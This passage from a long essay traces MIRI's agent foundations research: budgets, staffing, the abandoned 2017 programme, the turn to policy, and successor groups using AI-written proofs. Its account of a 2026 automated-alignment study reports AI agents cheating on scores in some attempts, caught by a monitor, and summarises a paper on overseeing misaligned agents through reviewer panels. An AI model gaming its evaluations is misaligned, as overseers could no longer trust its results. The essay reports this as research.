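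The hiring went nearly to plan. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI 2019). The spending figures below come from the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The employee counts include people who did no research. They come from copies of tax data in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* for 2018 and Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* for 2022.

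| Year | Spending ($ million) | MIRI's forecast ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.12 | 2.1–2.5 | About 11 researchers at the end of the year |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 2.8 | 26 employees |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 3.5, later 4.4–5.5 | 19 researchers at the end of the year |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 6.4–7.4 | 20 researchers expected from February |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 6–7.5 | |
| 2022 | 5.33 | | 32 employees |
| 2023 | 6.88 | | |
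| 2024 | 6.51 | 5.6 | |

MIRI's own figures differ slightly from those in its tax returns, partly because the returns spread the cost of items such as renovations over several years. In December 2020, MIRI expected its spending for the year to be slightly above $7.4 million. Its central forecast had been $6.8 million, and it attributed most of the excess to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

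From 2018 to 2020, MIRI spent $17.4 million, more than twice the $7.2 million it had spent in the previous five years. Some of this went to things other than research, including about $300,000 for a new office and about $170,000 for nine interns in 2018. MIRI also ran eight workshops that year to interest computer scientists in AI risk, and one participant joined the staff full time.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

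MIRI reported on the programme with less confidence each year. In May 2019, it described the previous year's progress as steady and significant, but significantly slower than it wanted. It attributed the slowness partly to the usual difficulties of writing software.

By December 2019, Soares was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet, but he told MIRI's donors that he felt less confused each week. For example, the researchers might notice that order theory, the mathematics of orderings such as rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Clearing up his own thinking had taken longer than he expected, but he still predicted exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI remained optimistic that more staff hours would speed up progress, and it planned to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021.

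A year later MIRI gave up that plan. In the December 2020 statement, Soares described the main private project as an attempt to develop practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He wrote that it had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as the focus of their efforts. He did not claim to have shown that the approach could never work.

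The judgement did not cover the Agent Foundations agenda. MIRI staff pointed this out when a LessWrong reader wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Some of the confusion came from the name, because the reader had been using "agent foundations" for any research into the basis of agency, which would include the 2017 programme.

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have implemented it badly, that the domain might be inherently difficult, or that the underlying theory might be flawed. Better engineering or management might have fixed a bad implementation, but a difficult domain might have required ideas that nobody had, and extra engineers would not have helped if the theory was flawed. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory. Outsiders could not judge for themselves because they had seen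 neither the theory nor the code.

Soares also gave a reason for stopping that did not depend on the cause of the stall. Alignment research has to be ready before people build the first AI systems of general human ability. A project that needs 30 years is a poor choice if those systems are likely to arrive in 15, even if it would eventually succeed. The decision therefore rested on estimates of how fast the work was going and how much time was left, and a change in either could have led to Soares's loss of hope.

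Working conditions during the pandemic may have hastened MIRI's decision to retreat from its 2017 programme. Many researchers had moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that the researchers got feedback sooner and ran more experiments on the most important questions, which led to more changes of direction, the biggest being the retreat from the 2017 programme.

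Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to different experiments. The leadership had no replacement programme ready and was just as pessimistic about most alignment proposals from other groups.

### From research to policy

Over the next two years, MIRI looked for better plans, supported both research programmes on a smaller scale and wrote up its views. According to its later summary, MIRI argued in these write-ups that people understood far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems and that nobody, MIRI included, had made much progress relative to what was required. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". When someone on LessWrong asked about MIRI's plan for solving alignment, a staff member answered that MIRI did not have one, but was looking for ideas with even a small chance of working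 and making sure they got funding.

MIRI took in $25.6 million in 2021 and ended the year with net assets of $29.6 million, by far the most in ProPublica's records. It could have afforded a much larger Agent Foundations team, but according to a footnote in the January 2024 strategy update, it made no effort to expand the team, which stayed the same size.

In its January 2024 update, MIRI explained why it had made policy and communications its priority during 2023. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, and in a poll that autumn the median forecast among its researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. MIRI also had more hope of government action, because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it predicted. Its main aim was now an international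 agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still planned to do research, but probably as a lower priority.

In another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky raised a further objection to technical work. They believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human cognition, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave the problem to the resulting smarter minds. This is an extreme version of the insight explanation, since it implies that no number of today's researchers would be enough.

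Others at MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart dissented in the update itself. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's longer-term advantage lay in research. She wanted more staff for experiments. She also wanted theoretical frameworks for safety standards that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. Rob Bensinger wrote that some of his MIRI colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.

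One of those readers argued that slow progress was weak evidence of a hopeless problem. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never took the final step, even after Albert Einstein published the theory. Progress in such a field can look impossible until someone with different assumptions arrives. This is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a slow decade, but MIRI's decision depended on when the breakthrough would come, which the argument doesn't help predict.

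### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In June 2024, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, had grown pessimistic about its work producing useful results in time and had turned to other priorities.

Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group hosted by MIRI and funded by money raised only for that purpose. They decided against both, but called some of the team's work "stellar".

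A reader asked why MIRI, which wanted to pause AI development, would give up research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought it was good that the research existed. This was a stronger judgement than saying there was too little time, because it applied even if governments bought more. MIRI still supported some other alignment research.

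Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the process leading to this decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research.

At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own and the wider field's technical research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In its statements from 2020 to 2024, MIRI did not say that the questions on its 2014 agenda had been the wrong ones.

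### How much the programme reveals about adding people

The 2017 programme looks like a test of whether more researchers bring faster progress. MIRI predicted that they would, hired nearly as many as it planned, and gave up its main project three years after announcing the expansion. If a shortage of researchers had been the main obstacle, MIRI should have seen more of the results it expected.

Soares's 2019 report suggests that ideas were scarce as well. He said he had spent the time clearing up confusions that kept the researchers from doing what they wanted, and extra engineers might not have helped much with that. In his 2018 update, he had called for rapid hiring but also observed that conceptual breakthroughs regularly come from small communities.

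However, fewer people worked on the programme than the size of the team suggests. Evan Hubinger, who was hired as a researcher in 2019, planned to continue his own public research on a different approach to alignment. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined in 2018, helped with the engineering projects but spent part of his time on programming languages that would be fast and reliable. Some of the others had been at MIRI for less than two years when Soares gave his verdict, and the pandemic had disrupted the last nine months.

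MIRI also became more secretive as it grew, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes. Demski, whom MIRI hired in 2017, thought secrecy had slowed the research significantly because it removed the feedback that public work receives, though he knew some colleagues believed the opposite. Highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he found it hard to see how it could do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that something would happen if the researchers got a good enough result, but he was never clear what.

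Demski and Soares were both reporting impressions, and both could be right. Working in private may help people come up with ideas, but outside criticism helps them find out sooner which ideas are wrong. If so, secrecy would have done the most harm in the later years of the programme, when MIRI had more people following up the original ideas.

The result is even less informative about agent foundations. The programme's engineers were building software, so their experience is a poor guide to whether ten more mathematicians would have found a theory of logical counterfactuals. There is also no public list of what the programme produced each year. The leadership could have lost hope and written the same statement if extra staff had doubled the pace of work on an approach that could never succeed, or if they had made no difference to a sound one.

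## Research after MIRI, with new groups and AI-written proofs

The researchers who left MIRI in June 2024 had no organisation to move to. In a comment on the newsletter announcing the split (MIRI, 2024), someone who had been advising the team described drafting an open letter against the decision, then changing their mind. The adviser reasoned that a separate organisation could raise its own money and choose its own research, while MIRI's leaders no longer had much hope in the work. But the team had not settled on a leader or an agenda, and its members were still applying for funding individually.

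### Small grants and one large one

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. According to a comment in the same discussion, it got only "relatively small amounts of funding". Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a $79,000 grant to AFFINE in 2025 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made through the fund. Even that grant may have been for a single project AFFINE hosted.

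Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, were better funded. Their group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), had no other members and spent about $400,000 in a year, according to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The money came from five sources, including MIRI and a British government research agency. Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing. Even with more money, she might not have hired anyone, since she listed failing to find a suitable person among the most likely ways the plan could go wrong.

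Much more money arrived in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment, launched a nonprofit with several colleagues, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution. It works on alignment theory and related experiments, and plans to automate as much of the research as it can. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the foundation took six weeks to decide and promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed $108 million is more than twice MIRI's total spending from 2013 to 2024.

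Resolution hired five people to continue MIRI's agent foundations research. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists them as Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen himself. They are working on how minds form concepts, on better foundations for game theory, and on trust and legitimacy, which continues Demski's work on when one agent can trust another. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

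Gillen does not expect this research to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he thinks slowing or stopping the race towards it is generally more important. MIRI's leaders held much the same view when they parted with the team. Gillen still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at the problem.

Agent foundations is only one of the areas that share Resolution's grant. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years of its launch, and it did not plan to take on people who still needed a lot of mentoring. Money is no longer the obvious limit on research. Resolution acknowledged that funders already had trouble spending their money because there were too few experienced researchers to start new teams, and that its own hiring might make this worse.

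### A conference series and a journal

The field also has regular meetings now. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The conference, the third in a series, had room for about 35 people, the same number that attended MIRI's five workshops in 2013.

The Alignment Journal gives theorists a place to publish with peer review. Kosoy sits on its senior editorial board, as does Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game". Its advisers include Paul Christiano and Marcus Hutter. The journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Reviewers may still be hard to find, since two of the four papers it listed as under review had no reviewers yet.

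One of those papers, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is about trusting an agent whose actions nobody can fully check. A panel of AI reviewers votes on each proposed action, and each reviewer approves only actions that are good by its own standards. Suppose a person cares equally about health and wealth, while one reviewer cares only about health and another only about wealth. Neither reviewer shares the person's goals, but if both have to approve, no action can reduce either health or wealth, so the person never ends up worse off than under the default plan. The paper works out exactly when such a panel is safe, including panels that let an action through despite a few objections.

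### Natural latents

The most developed recent work on concepts came from outside MIRI. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model of the same world. Their work bears on ontology identification, the 2014 agenda's problem of finding diamond in a world-model that has no atoms.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about everything they both observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. Suppose a factory packs socks in pairs. Half the pairs are red and half are blue, the two socks in a pair always match, and each sock has its own random flaws in the weave. Alice's hidden variable is the colour of the pair. It meets two conditions:

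- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the hidden variable, the parts are independent of each other. If she knows that the pair is red, looking at the left sock gives her no further information about the right one.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to work out the hidden variable. Either sock shows the colour of the pair.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature, knowing the details of one chunk of the gas doesn't help predict those of a distant chunk, and anyone can work out the temperature from any large chunk. The bias of a die meets only the first condition. The rolls are independent given the bias, but nobody can work out the bias from a single roll.

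Their main theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. The argument is short for the socks example.

1. Suppose that some value of Bob's variable leaves the colour open, with a 50% chance of red.
2. Bob's variable satisfies mediation, so given this value the two socks are independent.
3. The left sock is then red and the right one blue a quarter of the time, and the reverse another quarter of the time. Bob expects half of these pairs not to match.
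4. But Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and Alice knows that the socks in a pair always match. Every value of Bob's variable must therefore settle the colour.

Any probability of red other than 0 or 1 leads to the same contradiction. Bob may think in terms of dye chemistry and never use the word "red", but his variable still determines the colour.

Only this kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the left sock as his hidden variable, because once he knows the left sock, it can't vary with anything else. If Alice's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart even then, Bob must be able to work it out from the left sock alone. The same goes for the right sock, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

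Real concepts rarely fit the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions that allow for error. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. The coin's bias therefore almost determines which side comes up more often, and the theorem puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty.

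This is progress on a question that the 2014 agenda left open, but the theorem has strict conditions. The two agents must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and some situations contain no natural latent. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so someone who wanted to find diamond inside a trained neural network would still have to work out which combination of its internal variables to read. Some things people value may also not be natural latents.

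### Proof as a service

Since 2025, research groups have also been able to add labour by paying for AI systems. Resolution's first large demonstration concerned resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964.

Hironaka's theorem matters to singular learning theory, which studies how the set of a neural network's best settings affects what it learns. For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer is always zero. The model is perfect if *a* or *b* is zero, so its best settings form two crossing lines on a graph of *a* against *b*. Ordinary statistical theory fails at such a crossing because it assumes a single best point at the bottom of a smooth bowl. The best settings of real networks can form far more complicated shapes. The theorem lets mathematicians rewrite these shapes in new coordinates, where near any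 point the error behaves like a simple product such as *a*²*b*².

Resolution had AI agents formalise the theorem by writing its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a researcher and several agents first wrote a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into small steps. The researcher then put one agent in charge of carrying it out. That agent started others to do mathematics in ordinary notation, write Lean and check that the project was on course.

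The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution estimated the cost at $135,000, or about 22 cents a line. The total is a third of what CORAL spent in a year. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

Mathematicians already had a proof of Hironaka's theorem, and the detailed plan followed the literature closely. The project therefore shows how cheap skilled labour has become, but it is little evidence of whether agents can produce new ideas. The agents also depended on people to organise the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a similar experience with a larger proof. Its agents had some early success, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University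 had designed. The platform keeps a map of which statements depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next.

### Beating people at a measurable task

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI systems on alignment research. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, such as deception, flattering users and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each failure, they gave five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a training method that would fix it in a small model. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

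The score on each test measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. If the model began at 40% and reached 70%, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, even if the method closed 90% of the gap on the others. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept a further test hidden from the agents.

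Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods improved results on the hidden tests for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because Chen and colleagues took the agents' best result from about 150 attempts at each failure, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them.

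The agents were nevertheless much cheaper than people. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the graphics processors that trained the models. At that rate, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 cost of one person for eight hours.

The tests made this possible. An agent can try 150 methods, most of them poor, because each attempt gets a score within the hour and nobody has to judge which methods are good. The hidden test and the separate audits catch methods that raise the score without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could be tested this way. They contrast them with problems such as finding out what a model really knows, where people would have to judge the answers and might be fooled. Their monitoring system found cheating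 in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly running the same method again in the hope of a lucky score.

In another experiment, a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the finished product. This is a practical version of the successor problem in which the evidence for trust is a set of simulated conversations. This evidence is far easier to get than a proof, but it covers only the situations the auditor thinks to create.

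Most problems in agent foundations have no such score. For example, an agent can't propose 150 accounts of what would happen if it took the $5 bill and find out within the hour which is most accurate.

### New ideas or familiar ones

Agents can do more for such problems if they supply ideas as well as labour. In the Anthropic study, they mostly reused ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed a single published technique, in which the model learns from its own honest answers. For power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Their ideas did not become more varied as the scores rose.

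The experiment encouraged this because each run began with a survey of earlier work and training took only half an hour, so a familiar method was a sensible place to start. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The new methods did as well as the old ones or better on the tests the agents were trying to score well on. In the separate audits, the new method for power-seeking did much better than the old one, but the new method for flattery did worse.

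The same judge gave the human proposals 36 and 41, slightly less than the agents' ordinary winners, so if the agents were recycling old ideas, the experts were too. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Mathematics provides some evidence that AI can produce new ideas. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, thought an AI-written paper on one of Paul Erdős's problems had inadvertently revealed a closer link between how whole numbers factor and the theory of random processes than anyone had made explicit, although the literature had hinted at it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) expects AI to be at least as creative as the best living mathematicians "pretty soon". Some of his colleagues believe human ingenuity is special, but he thinks the evidence is against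 them.

Agent foundations has needed links between existing ideas before, for both logical induction and the shutdown problem, and a system that has read widely is well placed to notice such links. But Erdős had stated his problem exactly, so anyone could tell when a proof had solved it. A reader commenting on *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* adds that mathematicians often pose a famous problem as a bet that solving it will require a theory worth having, so if a machine settles it with standard techniques, they get the answer without the theory.

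### Are definitions getting cheaper too?

Researchers in agent foundations usually lack an exact statement to prove. With natural latents, for example, most of the achievement lies in choosing the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Once those are written down, the proof for the exact case takes a few lines. Resolution made the same point at its launch, writing that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". It added that AI systems did not yet have the best researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving.

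*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, by a theorist at AIXI Labs, considers what cheap proofs would do for this kind of work. The essay imagines three machines:

- One answers yes or no when asked whether a statement is provable. It would help to check whether a new definition leads to interesting theorems. But the theorist gets ideas for the next conjectures from proofs, not from verdicts.
- One supplies the proof as well. That would be much more useful, though the theorist worries that people who only read proofs get less practice in thinking with the concepts than people who write them.
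- One writes a good textbook on any mathematical subject. The theorist calls this a "game changer", because a textbook provides new concepts. To write one about AI safety, however, the machine would itself need to know which concepts matter.

By this account, AI systems in 2026 are weak versions of the machine that supplies proofs. The essay also describes Eliezer Yudkowsky asking at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, whether anyone's plan was really held up by an unsolved mathematical problem. The theorist concedes that nobody can explain how even unlimited proofs would lead to a safe superintelligence. MIRI's researchers used mathematics to become less confused, and a proof only helps with that if someone thinks about it.

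Some researchers expect AI to help with definitions directly. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI. They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret codes. Designers used to patch each code after someone broke it, until researchers defined exactly what security meant and built systems that met the definition. Researchers developed the definitions and systems together, because a new protocol could lead them to the right concept and an impossibility proof could show that a concept needed changing. RESI plans to use AI agents at every stage, including the search for weaknesses in proposed definitions.

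That part of the work probably already takes less time. An agent that can formalise Hironaka's theorem in a week could plausibly have found the flaw in Garrabrant's first proposal for logical uncertainty much sooner than he and Demski did. Theorists can now try many more definitions, including ones they expect to fail.

It is less clear that AI makes it easier to recognise a good definition, especially where researchers disagree about what the definition should achieve. Someone could build a test for theories of logical counterfactuals from cases where everyone agrees, such as taking the ten-dollar bill, and let agents search for a theory that passes. But in the Anthropic study, when agents worked to improve their results on only one test, their methods did not carry over to others. A theory that fitted a few agreed puzzles might likewise fail on the next one. Researchers also don't agree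 on the right answer in cases such as the bomb.

Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out how much AI can speed up this research, though he was not sure it would help much. He also worried that research on automating alignment might improve AI systems in general and leave less time to solve the problem. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid that kind of work.

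## Were people or ideas the scarce input?

Resolution can now pay for AI agents to do some kinds of research labour. From 2013 to 2024 MIRI had to find people, and it never had many working on agent foundations. If a lack of people held the agenda back, results should have come faster as the team grew. If a lack of ideas did, results should have depended on a few individuals, whatever the team's size.

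### Staff and results

The table shows the size of the team alongside the main public results. The staff figures for 2017 to 2020 include people who worked on the 2017 programme.

| Period | People | Main results and their authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One researcher on the full-time staff; 35 researchers attend five workshops | Tiling agents (Yudkowsky, Herreshoff); the sound infinite chain of theories (Christiano, Fallenstein) |
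| 2014–2015 | The research staff grows; Garrabrant joins in December 2015 | FairBot (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues); the shutdown problem (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues); reflective oracles (Fallenstein, Taylor, Christiano) |
| 2016 | MIRI plans to double its research team | Logical induction (Garrabrant, Taylor and three others); Bayesian players who can predict one another (Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein) |
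| 2017–2018 | About 11 researchers at the end of 2017 | Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky, Soares); "Embedded Agency" (Demski, Garrabrant) |
| 2019–2020 | 19 researchers at the end of 2019 | Cartesian frames (Garrabrant); infra-Bayesianism (Kosoy, Appel) |
| 2021–2024 | The Agent Foundations team stays the same size in 2021 and 2022, and leaves in June 2024 | Finite factored sets (Garrabrant) |

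Output rose with staff numbers until 2016, though from a low base. By Soares's count, MIRI released only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

Money was tight in those years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it took in, according to the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In September 2016, MIRI announced its largest grant so far and planned "another doubling of the research team" (MIRI 2016). That year's fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 less than its target. Later donations made up the difference, but MIRI still described itself as "fairly funding-constrained".

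A few people wrote most of the papers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) cites 12 papers and drafts that MIRI's researchers and their collaborators wrote between 2014 and 2016. Fifteen people contributed to these, but Fallenstein or Soares worked on nine of the 12. Fallenstein, Soares, Garrabrant or Taylor worked on all but two, one by Andrew Critch and one by Kosoy.

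This is weak evidence that ideas were scarce, because a small staff will write most of the papers whether or not its members are hard to replace. Garrabrant's history is more informative. He had thought about logical uncertainty for about two years before he joined the staff, and he found the criterion for logical induction two months later. Another mathematician hired that December would probably not have found it so soon.

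Output is harder to compare with staff numbers after 2017, because many of the new recruits were engineers for the other programme and MIRI kept much of its work private. The public record does show that Garrabrant produced two frameworks almost single-handedly around the time MIRI's research staff was largest.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It found MIRI's work unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised a long review. MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to learn what another recruit was likely to contribute.

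Four of the results existed as papers or drafts. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each one, and so did one or two outside academics. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

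Open Philanthropy's advisers judged most of MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more in that time. They also doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to reducing AI risk. Open Philanthropy refused a larger grant but still gave $500,000 for one year, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and partly in recognition of MIRI's early work on alignment.

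Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes estimates of how long it would take someone else to get the same results, ranging from a day or two to somewhat less than a year.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper received the highest estimate. They had programmed a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to reason about a copy of its own logic. That copy can reason about another copy, and so on to any chosen depth, if one assumes that enough very large infinite sets exist. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. Universities could train a few more each year but mostly taught more fashionable subjects. A qualified person could finish the programming in well under a year, though the reviewer thought the conceptual design was less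 predictable.

A paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor was at the other extreme. It covered forecasting when outcomes arrive after longer and longer delays, as they do for long computations. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. That reviewer also found several gaps in the published proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

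The same reviewer asked why the paper had not tried a standard method, which combines several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that the method fails on an example in the paper. In the example, outcomes come in runs, each longer than the one before. A single toss of a fair coin settles every outcome in a run, and the forecaster sees the outcomes only when the run is over. After a long run of heads, the method trusts whichever forecaster always says "heads", although the right forecast for the next run is still a 50% chance of heads.

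Reviewers were also lukewarm about a paper by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares on coherent probabilities for mathematical statements. One saw no reason to care about the particular properties the method guaranteed. Another wanted natural examples in which it gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that neither this paper nor the one on delayed outcomes was compelling by itself. He found them interesting together because the simplest methods for the two problems clashed, and attempts to combine their advantages had led to logical induction.

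Before the reviews, MIRI's Soares estimated a 57% to 65% chance that outside reviewers would rate each of these three papers "meh". He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it got the best one. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

The short estimates are not good evidence that more staff would have helped. They cover only the time needed to derive a result once someone has posed the question, and if ideas are scarce, posing the question is the slow part. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before the reviews, when he wrote that he expected any technique safe enough to use in a real system to have a very simple core, and a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but trivial ideas are also simple, so simplicity doesn't show that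 an idea is deep.

### The larger grant of 2017

Logical induction partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

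Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but it now had more confidence that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had given one result more weight than the rest of MIRI's output. Funders should judge a field this way when ideas are scarce and one good idea can make up for many failures.

The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. By the time of this grant, MIRI had begun its engineering programme, and most of the researchers it planned to hire that year were software engineers. The money therefore came too late to test what four to six more people would have done for agent foundations.

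### The case that ideas were scarce

MIRI's leaders did not think the agenda could absorb unlimited staff. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI wanted to put any further money into prizes for open technical questions, up to about $5 million. If MIRI had seen labour as its main shortage, it would probably have planned to keep hiring.

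Yudkowsky gave a bleaker account of the shortage in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought the field needed people who could notice a fatal difficulty without waiting for someone else to convince them of it, and he did not know how to train this ability. He wrote that he had tried "really really hard" to replace himself before his health deteriorated, and had failed.

He did not expect money to solve the problem, because paying $5 million each to people with famous achievements would not reliably produce great alignment research. Such people usually come from fields where anyone can soon tell whether a result is good, and he thought they might do much worse without that feedback. He conceded that very talented people in their twenties who were genuinely interested and had done the reading had a better chance than most. He had more hope, though still not much, for a promise to pay well for good work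 once it was done.

Yudkowsky's evidence was that nobody else had written a comparable list of the difficulties in the 21 years he had worked in the field. He allowed that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though he doubted it. The test is narrow, because a researcher who rejected some of his assumptions would not have written the same list but might have had useful ideas that he lacked.

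Soares offered a reason why even gifted recruits might not speed up the work. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagined that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, and adding people would not shorten any of them.

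- Ten people would need at least 100 years.
- Forty people would need 25 years. Four of them would take the long pieces, while the other 36 completed five short pieces each.
- Four hundred people would also need 25 years.

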